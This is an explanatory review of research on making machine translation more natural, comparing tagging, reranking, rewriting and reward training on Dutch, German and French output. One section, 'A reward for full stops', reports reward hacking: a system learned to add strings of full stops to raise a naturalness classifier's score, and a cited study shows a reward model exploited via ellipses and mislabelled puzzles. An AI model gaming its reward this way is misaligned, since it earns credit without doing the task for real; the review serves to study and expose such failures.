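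In one German–English example, the German sentence says that someone called Grüß had already taken part two years earlier in Bielefeld, aged 14. The baseline translated this as "Grüß was already there two years ago as a 14-year-old in Bielefeld," and the tagged system as "Grüß was in Bielefeld, Germany two years ago when he was 14 years old." An English-language newspaper might well add "Germany" for its readers, and the addition is true. But the tagged version also drops "already" and "there", so it no longer indicates that he took part in anything.

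This fits the idea that systems learn to add background from original text. English journalists explain where Bielefeld is, but a translator working into German may leave that out, producing a training pair with more detail on the English side. Back-translation alone doesn't explain the increase in additions, though, because the baseline also used it and had none.

The tag also introduced habits unrelated to good German. Spelling errors rose from 1 to 13, mainly because the tagged system tended to use pre-reform spellings such as *daß*. Minor punctuation errors rose from 57 to 72, mostly because of repeated punctuation marks. Older German texts contain the old spellings, and modern machine-translated text probably contains few of them, so the sorting step may have treated them as a sign of original text. A simple rule could correct the spelling afterwards, as Freitag and colleagues point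 out, but no comparable rule can restore an omitted clause.

### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason is the size of the change. In Riley and colleagues' French output, requesting original style barely affected vocabulary, raising the type-token ratio by less than 1%, from 0.258 to 0.260. In Freitag and colleagues' output, the ratio rose by about 7% in both directions, and BLEU on original source sentences fell by 4.6 points in each, nearly twice the drop in Riley and colleagues' French output. A small shift toward original style may mostly replace literal phrases with apt ones, while a larger shift may also lead the system to restructure sentences and lose parts of them. Lai and colleagues similarly predicted that a larger share of original text in training would make translations more natural but less accurate.

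The size of the push cannot be the whole explanation, because the push into German was about as strong as the push into English and did less damage. The quality of the starting system may also matter. The baseline made 142 accuracy errors in its German sample and only 24 in its English one. More natural wording can correct mistakes in a system that often translates too literally, but if the system rarely makes accuracy errors, the change has fewer to correct and can still introduce new ones. This fits the French result, since the untagged French system averaged 4.51 out of 6 and had room to improve. The explanation is still a guess, because it rests on only three language directions.

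The evaluations also measured different things. A rating out of six reflects a general impression, and the average can rise when many sentences get slightly better and a few get much worse. If translators had marked the French system's mistakes individually, they might have found the same shift from minor to major errors as in the German one. Freitag and colleagues' translators, however, did not assess the tagged system's "translated" style. In French, that comparison showed that most of the gain came from training with tags. Without it, we can't tell how many of the extra errors in translations into English came from requesting original style and how many from the tagged training itself.

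### Tagging and large language models

Both human evaluations tested dedicated translation systems that are now several years old. In their 2025 experiments, Liao and colleagues found that tags still have strong effects, but they also used a dedicated system. It had only 69 million adjustable values, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. The underlying problem persists in language models. *Lost in Literalism* traces their translationese to supervised training, the stage where developers train a model on example answers.

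A language model is trained on vast amounts of original text before it is trained on those examples, and users can ask it in plain language for natural wording. It may therefore need less steering than the older systems did, or respond to it differently. The error counts from 2022 are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current model would lose.

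## A test on Dutch novels: tagging, reranking and rewriting compared

Lai and colleagues compared tagging with two other ways of making translations more natural, reranking and rewriting, on the same set of English novels. They scored every system for both diversity and accuracy, so we can see how much accuracy each method lost and how much diversity it gained.

Their collection holds 531 English books with human translations into Dutch. They trained on 495 of the books, about 4.9 million sentence pairs, and used five to monitor training. They tested on the other 31, which contain about 303,000 sentences and range from *Ulysses* to *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The base model is a small Transformer that learned only from the training pairs.

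For tagging, the researchers added back-translated sentences from books originally written in Dutch to the human-translated pairs. They built one version with about a million of these sentences, a sixth of its training data, and another with 4.8 million, or half.

### How reranking and rewriting work

Reranking selects among the translation system's outputs without changing the system itself. The system produces several candidate translations of each sentence, and a classifier estimates how likely each one is to be original Dutch. In the simplest version, the developer keeps the candidate with the highest probability.

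Ploeger, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tailored Recovery of Lexical Diversity in Literary Machine Translation*, developed the version in this test. Their classifier distinguished original Dutch from machine translation with 85.9% accuracy. Its only input is the Dutch candidate, so a fluent mistranslation can get as high a probability as a correct translation.

Some novels are repetitive on purpose, so Ploeger and colleagues did not always keep the most original-looking candidate. In *The Old Man and the Sea*, Hemingway uses "said" for 170 of 184 pieces of direct speech, and a translator who kept varying the verb would change the style. They therefore sorted the 31 English books by lexical diversity and divided them into as many groups as there were candidates per sentence. Books in the most varied group got the candidate with the highest probability of being original, and books in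 the least varied group got the one with the lowest. The English text's lexical diversity is a sensible guide because its MTLD score correlated at 0.95 with that of the human translation.

Rewriting starts from a finished translation. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) machine-translated German news sentences into English and back, then trained a second system to turn the round-trip versions into the original sentences. Developers can run this rewriter on the output of any translation system.

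The rewriter has no access to the English source, so when a word looks wrong, it can only guess at the intended meaning. Sometimes the rest of the sentence provides enough context. In a report of an attack, one system translated "club" as *Club*, the kind people join. The rewriter changed it to *Schlagstock*, a truncheon, which fits a sentence about beating someone.

### What each method gained and lost

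| System | Type-token ratio | MTLD | CometKiwi (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.153 | 96.0 | – | – |
| Base model | 0.150 | 90.4 | 80.4 | 2.66 |
| Tagging, 1 million original sentences | 0.161 | 95.8 | 80.1 | 2.87 |
| Tagging, 4.8 million original sentences | 0.164 | 96.8 | 79.7 | 3.05 |
| Rewriting | 0.155 | 91.7 | 77.9 | 3.38 |
| Reranking | 0.157 | 104.3 | 72.4 | 4.86 |

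Every method raised both diversity measures and worsened both accuracy scores. BLEU and COMET put the systems in the same order for accuracy.

In the tagged systems, the first million original sentences raised MTLD by 5.4 points and the MetricX error by 0.21. The other 3.8 million raised MTLD by only 1.0 point more, but added another 0.18 to the error. The first million had already brought MTLD almost exactly to the human level and pushed the type-token ratio past it, so there was little left to gain. A developer trying to match human diversity rather than maximise it would have stopped at a million sentences or fewer and avoided the further loss of accuracy.

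Lai and colleagues also measured naturalness with a classifier trained to tell machine translation from original Dutch. It labelled 17.6% of the base model's sentences as original, compared with 36.9% for the smaller dose of tagging, 39.0% for the larger dose and 48.6% for the human translations. By this measure, increasing the dose still helped slightly.

Some of the loss from tagging may be unrelated to style. In this experiment, every Dutch sentence tagged "original" was paired with machine-made English, and every sentence tagged "translated" was paired with an English author's own words. The "original" tag therefore marks machine-made English as reliably as it marks original Dutch, so using it to request original style also labels the novelist's English as machine output. Caswell and colleagues' tag for back-translated text had the same double meaning, and using it at translation time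 lowered BLEU and increased copying.

Ploeger and colleagues ran their own version of tagging on the same books, with roughly a million original sentences. Their COMET score fell by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.7 for Lai and colleagues' smaller dose. That gap is larger than the one between Lai and colleagues' two doses. Both versions of tagging lost accuracy, but the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

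### Why reranking lost so much

The reranked system had by far the largest loss, with a MetricX error 83% above the base model's. The obvious suspect is the classifier, since it takes no account of meaning. But the candidates it chose from may have been bad to begin with, and Ploeger and colleagues' own results allow us to check, because they tried several ways of producing them. (Lai and colleagues' BLEU, COMET and MTLD figures for reranking match the last row below, so they seem to have used the same translations.)

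| Source of candidates | MTLD | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 90.2 | 32.3 | 0.824 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 92.5 | 30.9 | 0.815 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 93.3 | 30.1 | 0.810 |
| Beam search, 20 candidates | 93.3 | 29.0 | 0.802 |
| Top-p sampling, 10 candidates | 91.2 | 30.0 | 0.808 |
| Top-k sampling, 10 candidates | 104.3 | 21.2 | 0.745 |

Top-k sampling draws each word at random from a fixed number of the most probable options. Top-p sampling, as *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) explains, draws from the smallest set of words whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The difference matters when only one word is right. If that word has a probability of 97% and the threshold is 90%, top-p sampling will always pick it, but top-k sampling will pick another word about 3% of the time. If every word in a 20-word sentence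 carries that risk, the chance of at least one wrong word is 46%.

Every row used the same classifier and selection rule. COMET fell by 0.014 with ten candidates from beam search and by 0.079 with ten from top-k sampling, so more than four-fifths of the larger drop came from using top-k sampling instead of beam search.

The selection rule also makes the classifier an unlikely cause. With ten candidates, the 31 books fall into ten groups of three or four. Only one group gets the most original-looking translations, another gets the least original-looking ones, and the rest get something in between. Averaged over all the books, this is close to picking a candidate at random, so most of the rise in MTLD from 90 to 104 must come from sampling too.

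The classifier does have some effect. When Ploeger and colleagues always kept the top-ranked sample, every book had a higher MTLD than when they always kept the bottom-ranked one. But they did not report accuracy for those two settings, so we can't tell how much meaning is lost by selecting strongly for originality. Reranking's poor result in the Dutch test is good evidence against careless sampling but little evidence about naturalness classifiers.

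Sampling can do this much damage without a classifier. Marmonier and colleagues found that switching the smaller of their two NLLB systems from beam search to sampling raised its average MetricX error from 8.5 to 15.3. The larger system's error rose similarly. They sampled from the whole vocabulary, which is riskier than top-k sampling.

Some sampled candidates are good, however. Roberts and colleagues found that the quality of sampled translations varied more from sentence to sentence than that of beam search, with more sentences scoring 30 BLEU or higher. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (2024) compared candidate lists from beam search with lists from a cautious form of sampling that excludes very unlikely words. The beam-search lists had a better average score, but the best candidate in a sampled list tended to be better than the best from beam search.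 A reranker could find those good translations by checking candidates against the source, but it can't tell them from the bad ones if it considers only how Dutch a sentence looks.

Ploeger and colleagues' examples include both improvements and errors. For "The kid had no mother", the base model wrote *kind* ("child") and the reranked system wrote *joch* ("lad"), the human translator's choice and a better match for "kid". In a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*, the fisherman "shipped his oars" (brought them into the boat) and took a small line from under the bow. The tagged system wrote that he *verscheurde* ("tore up") his oars. The reranked system wrote *haalde* ("fetched"), close to the human translator's *haalde in* ("brought in"), and the researchers count this as a success. But the same translation has him pull the line out from under the boat (*boot*) instead of the bow, a word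 the base model had translated correctly.

### Rewriting worked better in German

In Dutch, rewriting lost more accuracy than either version of tagging and gained much less diversity. It had worked far better in the original German experiments.

On news first written in English, Freitag and colleagues' 2019 rewriter lowered BLEU from 38.2 to 32.2 for one year's test set. Yet human raters, who could see the source, judged 95.0% of the rewritten translations accurate, compared with 94.4% before rewriting. Fluency ratings also rose, from 4.49 to 4.59 out of 5. When the researchers applied the rewriter to a stronger system, accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.2%. These gains are too small to prove that rewriting improves accuracy, but, as in Riley and colleagues' French test, human ratings did not fall when BLEU did.

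However, the raters only had to say whether the translation factually contradicted the source. A translation can leave out a clause without contradicting the source, so the test could miss the kind of omission that translators later found in tagged output.

The amount of training data might also explain the difference. The German rewriter was trained on up to 216 million sentences, though 24 million worked about as well. Lai and colleagues used 4.8 million Dutch sentences, and Ploeger and colleagues used about a million. But the two Dutch rewriters lost similar amounts of accuracy, 1.9 and 1.6 COMET points, so nearly five times as much data did not visibly help.

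Novels may be harder to rewrite without the source. A news sentence about a beating makes it fairly clear what kind of club is meant, whereas figurative or deliberately odd prose gives fewer clues. Nobody has tested this. People would first have to rate the Dutch output, because automatic scores may exaggerate the loss in Dutch, as BLEU did in German.

### The hockey-fields sentence

The "community bicycles" and the old spelling *algemeene* both come from translations of a sentence in George Orwell's *1984* about a young woman's air of "hockey-fields and cold baths and community hikes". Lai and colleagues use the sentence to illustrate the drawbacks of tagging. The table below shows how each version translated three phrases from it. The last row is from a system they trained with rewards for both naturalness and meaning.

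| Version | "community hikes" | "general clean-mindedness" | "managed to carry about with her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | *groepsuitstapjes* (group outings) | *algemene geestelijke reinheid* (general purity of mind) | *om zich wist te verspreiden* (managed to spread around her) |
| Base model | *plattelandskantoren* (rural offices) | *algehele schoonheid* (overall beauty) | *met zich mee kon nemen* (could take with her) |
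| Tagging, 4.8 million | *gemeenschapsfietsen* (community bicycles) | *algemeene properheid* (general cleanliness) | *met haar wist rond te voeren* (managed to carry around with her) |
| Reward training | *gemeenschapshikes* (community hikes) | *algemene properheid* (general cleanliness) | *met zich mee kon dragen* (could carry with her) |

The researchers cite the bicycles as a case where tagging may score well on diversity while straying from the content. That is fair, but the base model's "rural offices" are even further from a hike, and that compound is just as unusual.

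The tagged system does somewhat better on the other two phrases. Its "cleanliness" misses the prudishness of "clean-mindedness" but is closer than the base model's "beauty". It also keeps the sense of "managed to", which the base model weakens to "could". But it uses the obsolete spelling *algemeene*, and it has *met haar* where Dutch needs *met zich*, so "her" would normally mean another woman. It is hard to say which translation is worse overall.

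So the sentence shows how a mistranslation can be mistaken for rich vocabulary, but it can't show that tagging caused the mistake. The evidence against tagging is that its average scores over 31 books were lower than the base model's in both research teams' experiments.

The reward-trained system's *gemeenschapshikes* has the opposite fault. It keeps the meaning by attaching the English word "hikes" to a Dutch word, which a Dutch novelist probably wouldn't do. The human translator's "group outings" is less exact but much more natural.

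### How far to trust the averages

Neither team had people rate the translations systematically. A native speaker inspected some of Ploeger and colleagues' output, but all the accuracy scores were computed automatically. The researchers warn that such scores may not match human judgment well, especially for literature. Three of the four scores depend on a human reference translation, so they tend to undervalue freer wording.

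CometKiwi uses no reference translation, but it may have its own bias. Griebel and Underwood compared its scores with how closely the grammar of translated novels resembled that of text originally written in English. Among human translations of similar length, paragraphs with a closer resemblance scored slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.08. The correlation was −0.05 for Google Translate and close to zero for TranslateGemma. Griebel and Underwood suggest that CometKiwi may favour wording that stays close to the source, in which case it would give natural translations lower scores even when they are accurate.

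The correlation could also reflect a real loss of meaning, since translators who write freely may stray further from what the source says. CometKiwi does track meaning to some extent. When Griebel and Underwood translated TranslateGemma's English back into the original language, the results tended to be closer to the source text for paragraphs with higher CometKiwi scores.

A bias this weak could plausibly account for much of tagging's drop of 0.3 to 0.7 points, but hardly for reranking's drop of 8 points. So the evidence that top-k sampling made translations lose meaning is strong, while the evidence that tagging did is suggestive. All four scores got worse with each dose, which strengthens the case against tagging, though a bias toward conventional wording could produce that pattern too.

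The experiments also cover only one language pair, English and Dutch, which are closely related. Both teams used small models that translate each sentence separately, so the models cannot use the rest of the chapter to work out what an ambiguous word means. Language models can process a whole document at once.

### Rewriting by language models

Macken (2024), in *Machine Translation Meets Large Language Models*, tested rewriting with ChatGPT using GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. DeepL, a commercial translation system, had translated three short American stories into Dutch. Macken asked ChatGPT to edit these drafts and compared its changes with those that experienced literary translators made to the same drafts. Macken told ChatGPT to leave a translation alone if it was already faithful to the source's meaning and style.

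ChatGPT's vocabulary was more varied than the machine draft's in all three stories. Macken classified every change made by ChatGPT and by three professional translators per story. Across the three stories, ChatGPT replaced words with synonyms 64 times, while the professionals averaged 23. It made 15 changes that damaged the translation, while the professionals averaged just over three. In one case, ChatGPT added the word *plek* ("place") to the translation of "this one wasn't for her", so the Dutch meant that a place was not for her.

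ChatGPT corrected about as many errors as the professionals, making 41 corrections against their average of 37. Macken concludes that ChatGPT also corrected fewer errors than they did, but that is true only as a share of all changes (18% against 21%), because ChatGPT made more changes overall. So most of the harm came from editing things that did not need it. The sample is small, with under a thousand words of English, and Macken did all the classifying alone.

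A later test by Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, covered more languages. They machine-translated English chatbot requests into 12 languages to make training data, then had Gemma 3, a Google language model, rephrase each translation to sound natural. A measure of word-sequence variety rose from 0.88 to 0.90. The team also checked 100 requests with XCometXL, a learned accuracy score that here used only the source and the translation. The score fell in seven of the 12 languages, but the average fell only from 79.5 to 79.4.

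Some languages changed by more than that average, in both directions. Czech lost 3.0 points and Slovak 2.4, while Basque gained 2.9 and Greek 1.7. Basque had the worst translations to start with, which fits the idea that rewriting helps poor translations most, but Latvian also started low and lost a point. Mora and colleagues caution that a lower score shows only that the rephrased request follows the English less closely, not that it is worse.

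The most recent evidence is more encouraging. Marmonier and colleagues asked six versions of current open-weight language models to translate texts into 54 languages and then improve their own drafts. The translations became less literal with each revision. From the first draft to the second, the average error estimated by MetricX also fell for five of the six models. For the strongest, Gemma 4, it fell from 3.50 to 3.35. Gemma 4's error rose to 4.10 by the fifth draft, but the models had stopped revising most texts by then, so the later averages cover a different and much smaller set.

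The same models also edited drafts by human translators. Gemma 4 lowered the average error from 3.02 to 2.76, while two versions of Olmo 3, a weaker model, raised it above 5. In both experiments, the models were told to produce better translations, with no mention of naturalness or variety. They could also check against the full source document, which neither the Dutch classifier nor the 2019 rewriter had.

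## Training on a naturalness reward, with and without a reward for meaning

Reinforcement learning uses a score for naturalness to change the translation system itself. The system produces a translation, one or more programs give it a rating, called the reward, and training makes highly rated translations more probable. Tagging uses no such score, and reranking uses one only to choose among finished translations. Reinforcement learning needs no examples of natural translations to copy, but the system will also learn anything else that raises the rating.

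Lai and colleagues used this method to continue training their Dutch base model. Some versions got a reward for naturalness alone, one got a reward for meaning alone, and others got both.

### How a translation earns its reward

For each English training sentence, the system samples one Dutch translation, and two programs score it. A naturalness classifier is given only the Dutch and estimates the probability that the sentence is of the more natural kind. COMET scores the translation's accuracy, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

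Each score has a pass mark. A naturalness score below 0.5 counts as zero, and so does a COMET score below 0.85. If either score is zero, the translation earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that lies closer to the lower number:

reward = 2 / (1/naturalness + 1/COMET)

| Naturalness | COMET | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
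| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |

Among translations that pass both thresholds, naturalness can change the reward much more than COMET can, because passing COMET scores differ by at most 0.15 while naturalness scores can differ by 0.5. With naturalness at 0.90, raising COMET from 0.85 to a perfect 1 lifts the reward from 0.87 to 0.95, whereas with COMET at 0.88, raising naturalness from 0.5 to 1 lifts it from 0.64 to 0.94.

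The harmonic mean adds to this, because it gives more weight to whichever score is lower. At a naturalness of 0.55 and a COMET of 0.92, a small gain in naturalness raises the reward (0.92/0.55)², or 2.8, times as much as an equal gain in COMET. COMET therefore works mainly as a pass mark. For a translation with a naturalness of 0.90, a slip in meaning that lowers COMET from 0.92 to 0.86 lowers the reward by only 0.03, and raising naturalness to 0.97 would make up the loss.

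The pass mark is high, though. The base model's COMET score averaged 82.3 out of 100 on the test novels, so a typical translation would get no reward, however natural it was. That average also comes from beam search, and sampled translations tend to be worse, so most samples quite possibly got no reward.

### From the reward to a change in the system

The training formula looks much like the ordinary one:

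reward loss = −(1/m) · Σ reward · log p(ŷᵢ | ŷ₁ … ŷᵢ₋₁, x)

Here ŷ is a translation sampled from the system itself, whereas the ordinary loss uses the human translation. A sample with a reward of 0.88 is effectively a training example with a weight of 0.88, and a sample with a reward of 0 has no effect on training.

Because the reward is never negative, training never directly discourages a bad translation. Suppose the system has two ways of translating a sentence, with rewards of 0.88 and 0.69. Training reinforces both whenever they come up, the first slightly more. The usual remedy is to subtract a running average of past rewards. With an average of 0.78, the two translations would count as +0.10 and −0.09, so training would reinforce the first and discourage the second.

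Subtracting the average reward can make a large difference. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) used BLEU as the reward to adapt a German–English system to a new kind of text. Plain rewards raised its BLEU score from 20.4 to 22.6, and subtracting the average raised it to 24.5. The formula that Lai and colleagues give doesn't include this subtraction, so their experiments may understate how much a naturalness reward can change a system, for better or worse.

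The last ingredient is an anchor, which keeps the system from drifting too far from what it has already learned. Lai and colleagues kept the ordinary loss on human translations, at half weight:

total loss = 0.5 · ordinary loss + reward loss

A sampled translation with a reward of 0.88 counts for more than the human translation of the same sentence. But if the sample fails a pass mark, only the human translation counts.

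According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most language model developers use a different anchor. They penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the new system's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a copy saved before the reward training. Lai and colleagues avoided this because running a second model takes a lot of computing power. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) offers some theoretical support for their choice. It argues that learned rewards become inaccurate on outputs unlike those the scoring model learned from, and that a supervised loss helps keep a system away from such outputs.

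A KL penalty would keep the system close to the base model, including its poor vocabulary, while the ordinary loss keeps it close to human translations. The ordinary loss therefore seems the better choice for a system that is supposed to write more like a person.

### Three definitions of natural

Lai and colleagues built three naturalness classifiers from BERTje, a Dutch language model. The original-over-human classifier rewards text for resembling books originally written in Dutch and penalises it for resembling books that people translated into Dutch. The human-over-machine classifier rewards text for resembling human translation rather than the base model's output. The original-over-machine classifier rewards text for resembling original Dutch rather than the base model's output.

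The table shows how often each classifier gave its "natural" label to sentences from the 31 test novels.

| Classifier | Human translation | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Original-over-human | 32.9% | 28.1% |
| Human-over-machine | 69.3% | 18.9% |
| Original-over-machine | 48.6% | 17.6% |

The original-over-human classifier wrongly labels about a third of these human translations as original. It also barely separates human translation from the base model's output, so it is a poor guide to what is wrong with machine translation. The human-over-machine classifier separates the two much better.

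The two classifiers that reward original Dutch may also respond to subject matter, as one of Riley and colleagues' French classifiers probably did. If a classifier scores a sentence as original Dutch partly because it mentions Utrecht, a system translating a novel about Chicago can't earn that part of the reward without changing the story. The human-over-machine classifier learned from two sets of translations of English novels, so subject matter would have helped it less. Nobody has checked how much the Dutch classifiers rely on subject matter.

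Newer systems can use a language model to judge naturalness. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that penalises phrases a native speaker would not use and provides one of several rewards.

### Results with the anchor in place

The second column of the next table shows how often the reward classifier labeled translations "natural" before and after training. All the trained versions kept the anchor.

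| Reward | "Natural" label, before → after | Type-token ratio | MTLD | CometKiwi (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.150 | 90.4 | 80.4 | 2.66 |
| COMET alone | – | 0.147 | 90.9 | 80.7 | 2.64 |
| Original-over-human alone | 28.1% → 30.3% | 0.137 | 26.8 | 80.0 | 2.75 |
| Original-over-human and COMET | 28.1% → 34.0% | 0.145 | 91.0 | 79.9 | 2.83 |
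| Human-over-machine alone | 18.9% → 24.7% | 0.149 | 91.2 | 80.2 | 2.67 |
| Human-over-machine and COMET | 18.9% → 33.4% | 0.150 | 93.3 | 80.6 | 2.63 |
| Original-over-machine alone | 17.6% → 22.4% | 0.149 | 90.8 | 80.3 | 2.65 |
| Original-over-machine and COMET | 17.6% → 28.2% | 0.150 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 2.75 |

With this anchor, a reward for naturalness alone didn't ruin accuracy, even though the classifier has no access to the English. The MetricX error stayed within 0.01 of the base model's for two of the three classifiers and rose by 0.09 for the original-over-human one. Naturalness didn't improve much either, so the training had only a mild effect.

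Adding COMET did not reliably protect meaning. Both accuracy scores in the table improved with the human-over-machine classifier but got worse with the two classifiers that reward original Dutch. With all three classifiers, though, the naturalness score rose more when COMET was added than with the naturalness reward alone. Lai and colleagues suggest that the two rewards interact in complicated ways. The COMET pass mark may remove garbled samples that happen to look natural, so the system learns from fewer but better examples.

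Training on COMET alone also failed to raise the COMET score, which fell from 82.3 to 81.9, another sign that the reward signal was weak. Stronger training can raise such a score without improving the translation. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that BLEU fell rapidly when COMET or CometKiwi was the only measure of quality in the reward.

### The best combined system

Combining COMET with the human-over-machine classifier gave the best results. This system beat the base model on MTLD (93.3 against 90.4), CometKiwi (80.6 against 80.4) and MetricX (2.63 against 2.66). The reward included neither CometKiwi nor MetricX, so they are better evidence than COMET, though CometKiwi belongs to the same family of scores as COMET.

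The accuracy gains are too small to mean much. BLEU fell slightly, from 32.5 to 32.1, and training on COMET alone gave almost the same CometKiwi and MetricX scores. Accuracy seems to have stayed level while diversity rose. MTLD rose about halfway to the human translations' score of 96.0, and it increased in all 31 novels, so the average gain isn't due to a few unusual books.

Tagging with a million original sentences had raised MTLD to 95.8, but it also raised the MetricX error to 2.87. Reward training therefore looks safer, though its gain in diversity is smaller. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had also tried tagging with fewer original sentences. A quarter of a million might have produced a similar gain in diversity with little loss of accuracy.

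The best system's output also had fewer marks of machine translation than the base model's but, if anything, more marks of human translation, so it did not move closer to original Dutch in every respect. The classifier that distinguishes original Dutch from machine translation labelled 26.6% of its sentences as original, up from 17.6% for the base model. The classifier that distinguishes original Dutch from human translation labelled 26.1% as original, down from 28.1%.

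Lai and colleagues think the other two classifiers did worse because their reward pulled the system toward original Dutch while the ordinary loss pulled it toward human translations. With the human-over-machine classifier, the reward and the loss both pulled it toward human translations. Lai and colleagues expect rewards for original text to work better when the training data includes translations out of the target language, because the ordinary loss would then also train the system on original text.

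### The collapse in MTLD

The table shows that when the original-over-human classifier was the only reward, the share of translations it labeled "natural" rose slightly, from 28.1% to 30.3%, but MTLD fell from 90.4 to 26.8. An MTLD that low means that words repeat heavily within stretches of about 27 words. Lai and colleagues do not explain the fall.

Yule's I also fell, from 3.54 to 1.95, so the MTLD figure is probably not a misprint. But the type-token ratio fell by only 9%, and the share of words among the thousand most common rose only from 67.7% to 70.0%. The system had kept most of its vocabulary but was repeating something within short stretches of text. The repetition had little effect on the accuracy scores, which would be surprising if the system had been repeating whole phrases.

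Repeated punctuation would fit the result if the program that computed MTLD counted punctuation marks as words. This is a guess, but Lai and colleagues did find that reward training led to this kind of repetition.

### A reward for full stops

In one example, the system's Dutch translation of a sentence about a man who photographs abandoned things was fine except that it ended with a dozen or so full stops. Lai and colleagues explain that some of the training data contained repeated punctuation, and that the system produced it because it raised the reward. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

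Freitag and colleagues' tagged system also repeated punctuation, although nobody had trained it on a naturalness score. The repetition may therefore come from the original text. If original sentences end in a row of dots more often than translated ones, a classifier can use the dots as evidence of originality, even though they don't show how good the Dutch is. A system that learns to add dots then makes its sentences look more original to the classifier without changing any words.

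*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) had earlier reported a very similar problem in Chinese–English translation. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues trained a scoring model on errors that experts had marked in translations, then used it to reward a translation system for each word. The scoring model rated an ellipsis ("...") as nearly perfect wherever it appeared, and soon more than three-quarters of the sampled translations contained one. This kind of problem can therefore occur with rewards learned from human judgments of translation errors, not only with naturalness classifiers.

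A rare labelling error in a scoring model's training data can cause widespread errors in a system trained to score well on it. Pang and colleagues showed this with Sudoku puzzles, which a program can check for validity. They trained a scoring model on a million puzzles, including 500 invalid ones that were labelled valid and all ended in a 7. The model was right 99.3% of the time on held-out puzzles. When they used it as the reward, about 85% of the generated puzzles ended in a 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. Similarly, a naturalness classifier that does well on ordinary books may still be badly wrong about text from a system trained to score well on it.

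Lai and colleagues deleted repeated punctuation marks from the finished translations. This cleaned up the output but left the incentive in place, so part of the training still went into learning to produce dots. The fix also works only because a row of dots is easy to notice. A developer would have much more trouble spotting a slight overuse of certain words, for example.

### Results without the anchor

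Lai and colleagues also trained the three combined systems on the rewards alone, without the ordinary loss. Each cell gives the figure with that loss first and the figure without it second.

| Classifier combined with COMET | "Natural" label | BLEU | MetricX (lower is better) | Type-token ratio | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original-over-human | 34.0% / 43.5% | 29.7 / 21.8 | 2.83 / 3.59 | 0.145 / 0.138 | 91.0 / 88.0 |
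| Human-over-machine | 33.4% / 52.2% | 32.1 / 24.1 | 2.63 / 3.06 | 0.150 / 0.121 | 93.3 / 92.4 |
| Original-over-machine | 28.2% / 49.5% | 31.5 / 24.4 | 2.75 / 3.19 | 0.150 / 0.139 | 91.8 / 93.1 |

All three classifier scores rose sharply. The original-over-human classifier labelled 43.5% of the small translation system's sentences as originally written in Dutch, compared with 32.9% of the sentences translated by professionals.

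Accuracy fell in every case. Freer wording could explain some of the seven or eight points lost on BLEU, but CometKiwi, which uses no reference, also fell. COMET dropped below the base model's 82.3 in all three systems, to as low as 78.0, even though it was half of the reward. The pass mark helps explain why, since a translation below it gets no reward but training does not discourage it either, and greater accuracy above the mark adds little reward.

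In these experiments, the anchor protected meaning more than the COMET reward did. The MetricX error was never above 2.75 with the anchor and no COMET reward, and never below 3.06 with COMET and no anchor. The researchers did not report a system trained on naturalness alone without the anchor, so we can't tell how much COMET protected meaning on its own.

Pang and colleagues warn that an anchor is not a complete solution. They found the strength of their KL penalty hard to set, and in some experiments even a strong penalty did not remove the unwanted behaviour. The repeated punctuation in Dutch also appeared despite an anchor.

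### When naturalness and diversity part ways

Without the reward for meaning, the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) fell to between 0.121 and 0.139, compared with 0.150 for the base model and 0.153 for the human translations. The systems used a less varied vocabulary even though their classifiers rated the translations as more natural.

The diversity scores without the anchor, however, are more mixed than Lai and colleagues suggest. They describe the scores as worse with two exceptions, but MTLD rose for the original-over-machine system, and CDU, which measures how evenly a system uses the available translations of a word, improved for all three systems. A system that used a smaller vocabulary across a novel would have a lower type-token ratio, but its MTLD need not fall if it avoided repeating words within a page.

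Reinforcement learning may itself narrow a system's vocabulary. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a system mostly samples words it already considers likely. If the rewards are all positive, those words gain probability first, even when a rarer word would earn more. In their simulations, likely words gained probability first even when every word earned the same reward. In a real German–English system, the next-word probabilities became more concentrated, and their average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

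Kiegeland and Kreutzer dispute that this effect explains why reinforcement learning improves translations, but they also found that probability became more concentrated in all their variants. When the system trained further on a familiar kind of text, flattening the probabilities during sampling roughly halved the increase in the top ten words' probability and left BLEU almost unchanged.

This may have caused the narrower Dutch vocabulary, but that hasn't been tested. Beam search already favours the most likely words, so making them even more likely may not change its choices. But a network uses the same learned values for every sentence, so making a common word more likely in one context could also push it past a rarer word that had been slightly ahead in another. The anchor would counteract this, because human translations keep supplying the rarer words.

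Lai and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, which is that the classifiers may respond to features of natural Dutch other than varied vocabulary. Word order and idiom are plausible candidates, and a plain sentence with good Dutch word order can be more natural than a colourful one without it. Until Dutch readers judge the translations, we can't tell how much of the rise to 43.5% reflects better Dutch and how much comes from quirks like the full stops.

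Naturalness classifiers and diversity scores are therefore separate proxies that can rank methods differently, so a developer has to watch both. The larger dose of tagging and the human-over-machine reward without an anchor led to almost the same MetricX error (3.05 and 3.06). The reward-trained system scored higher on the human-over-machine classifier (52.2% to 43.2%), but tagging scored higher on MTLD (96.8 to 92.4) and the type-token ratio (0.164 to 0.121).

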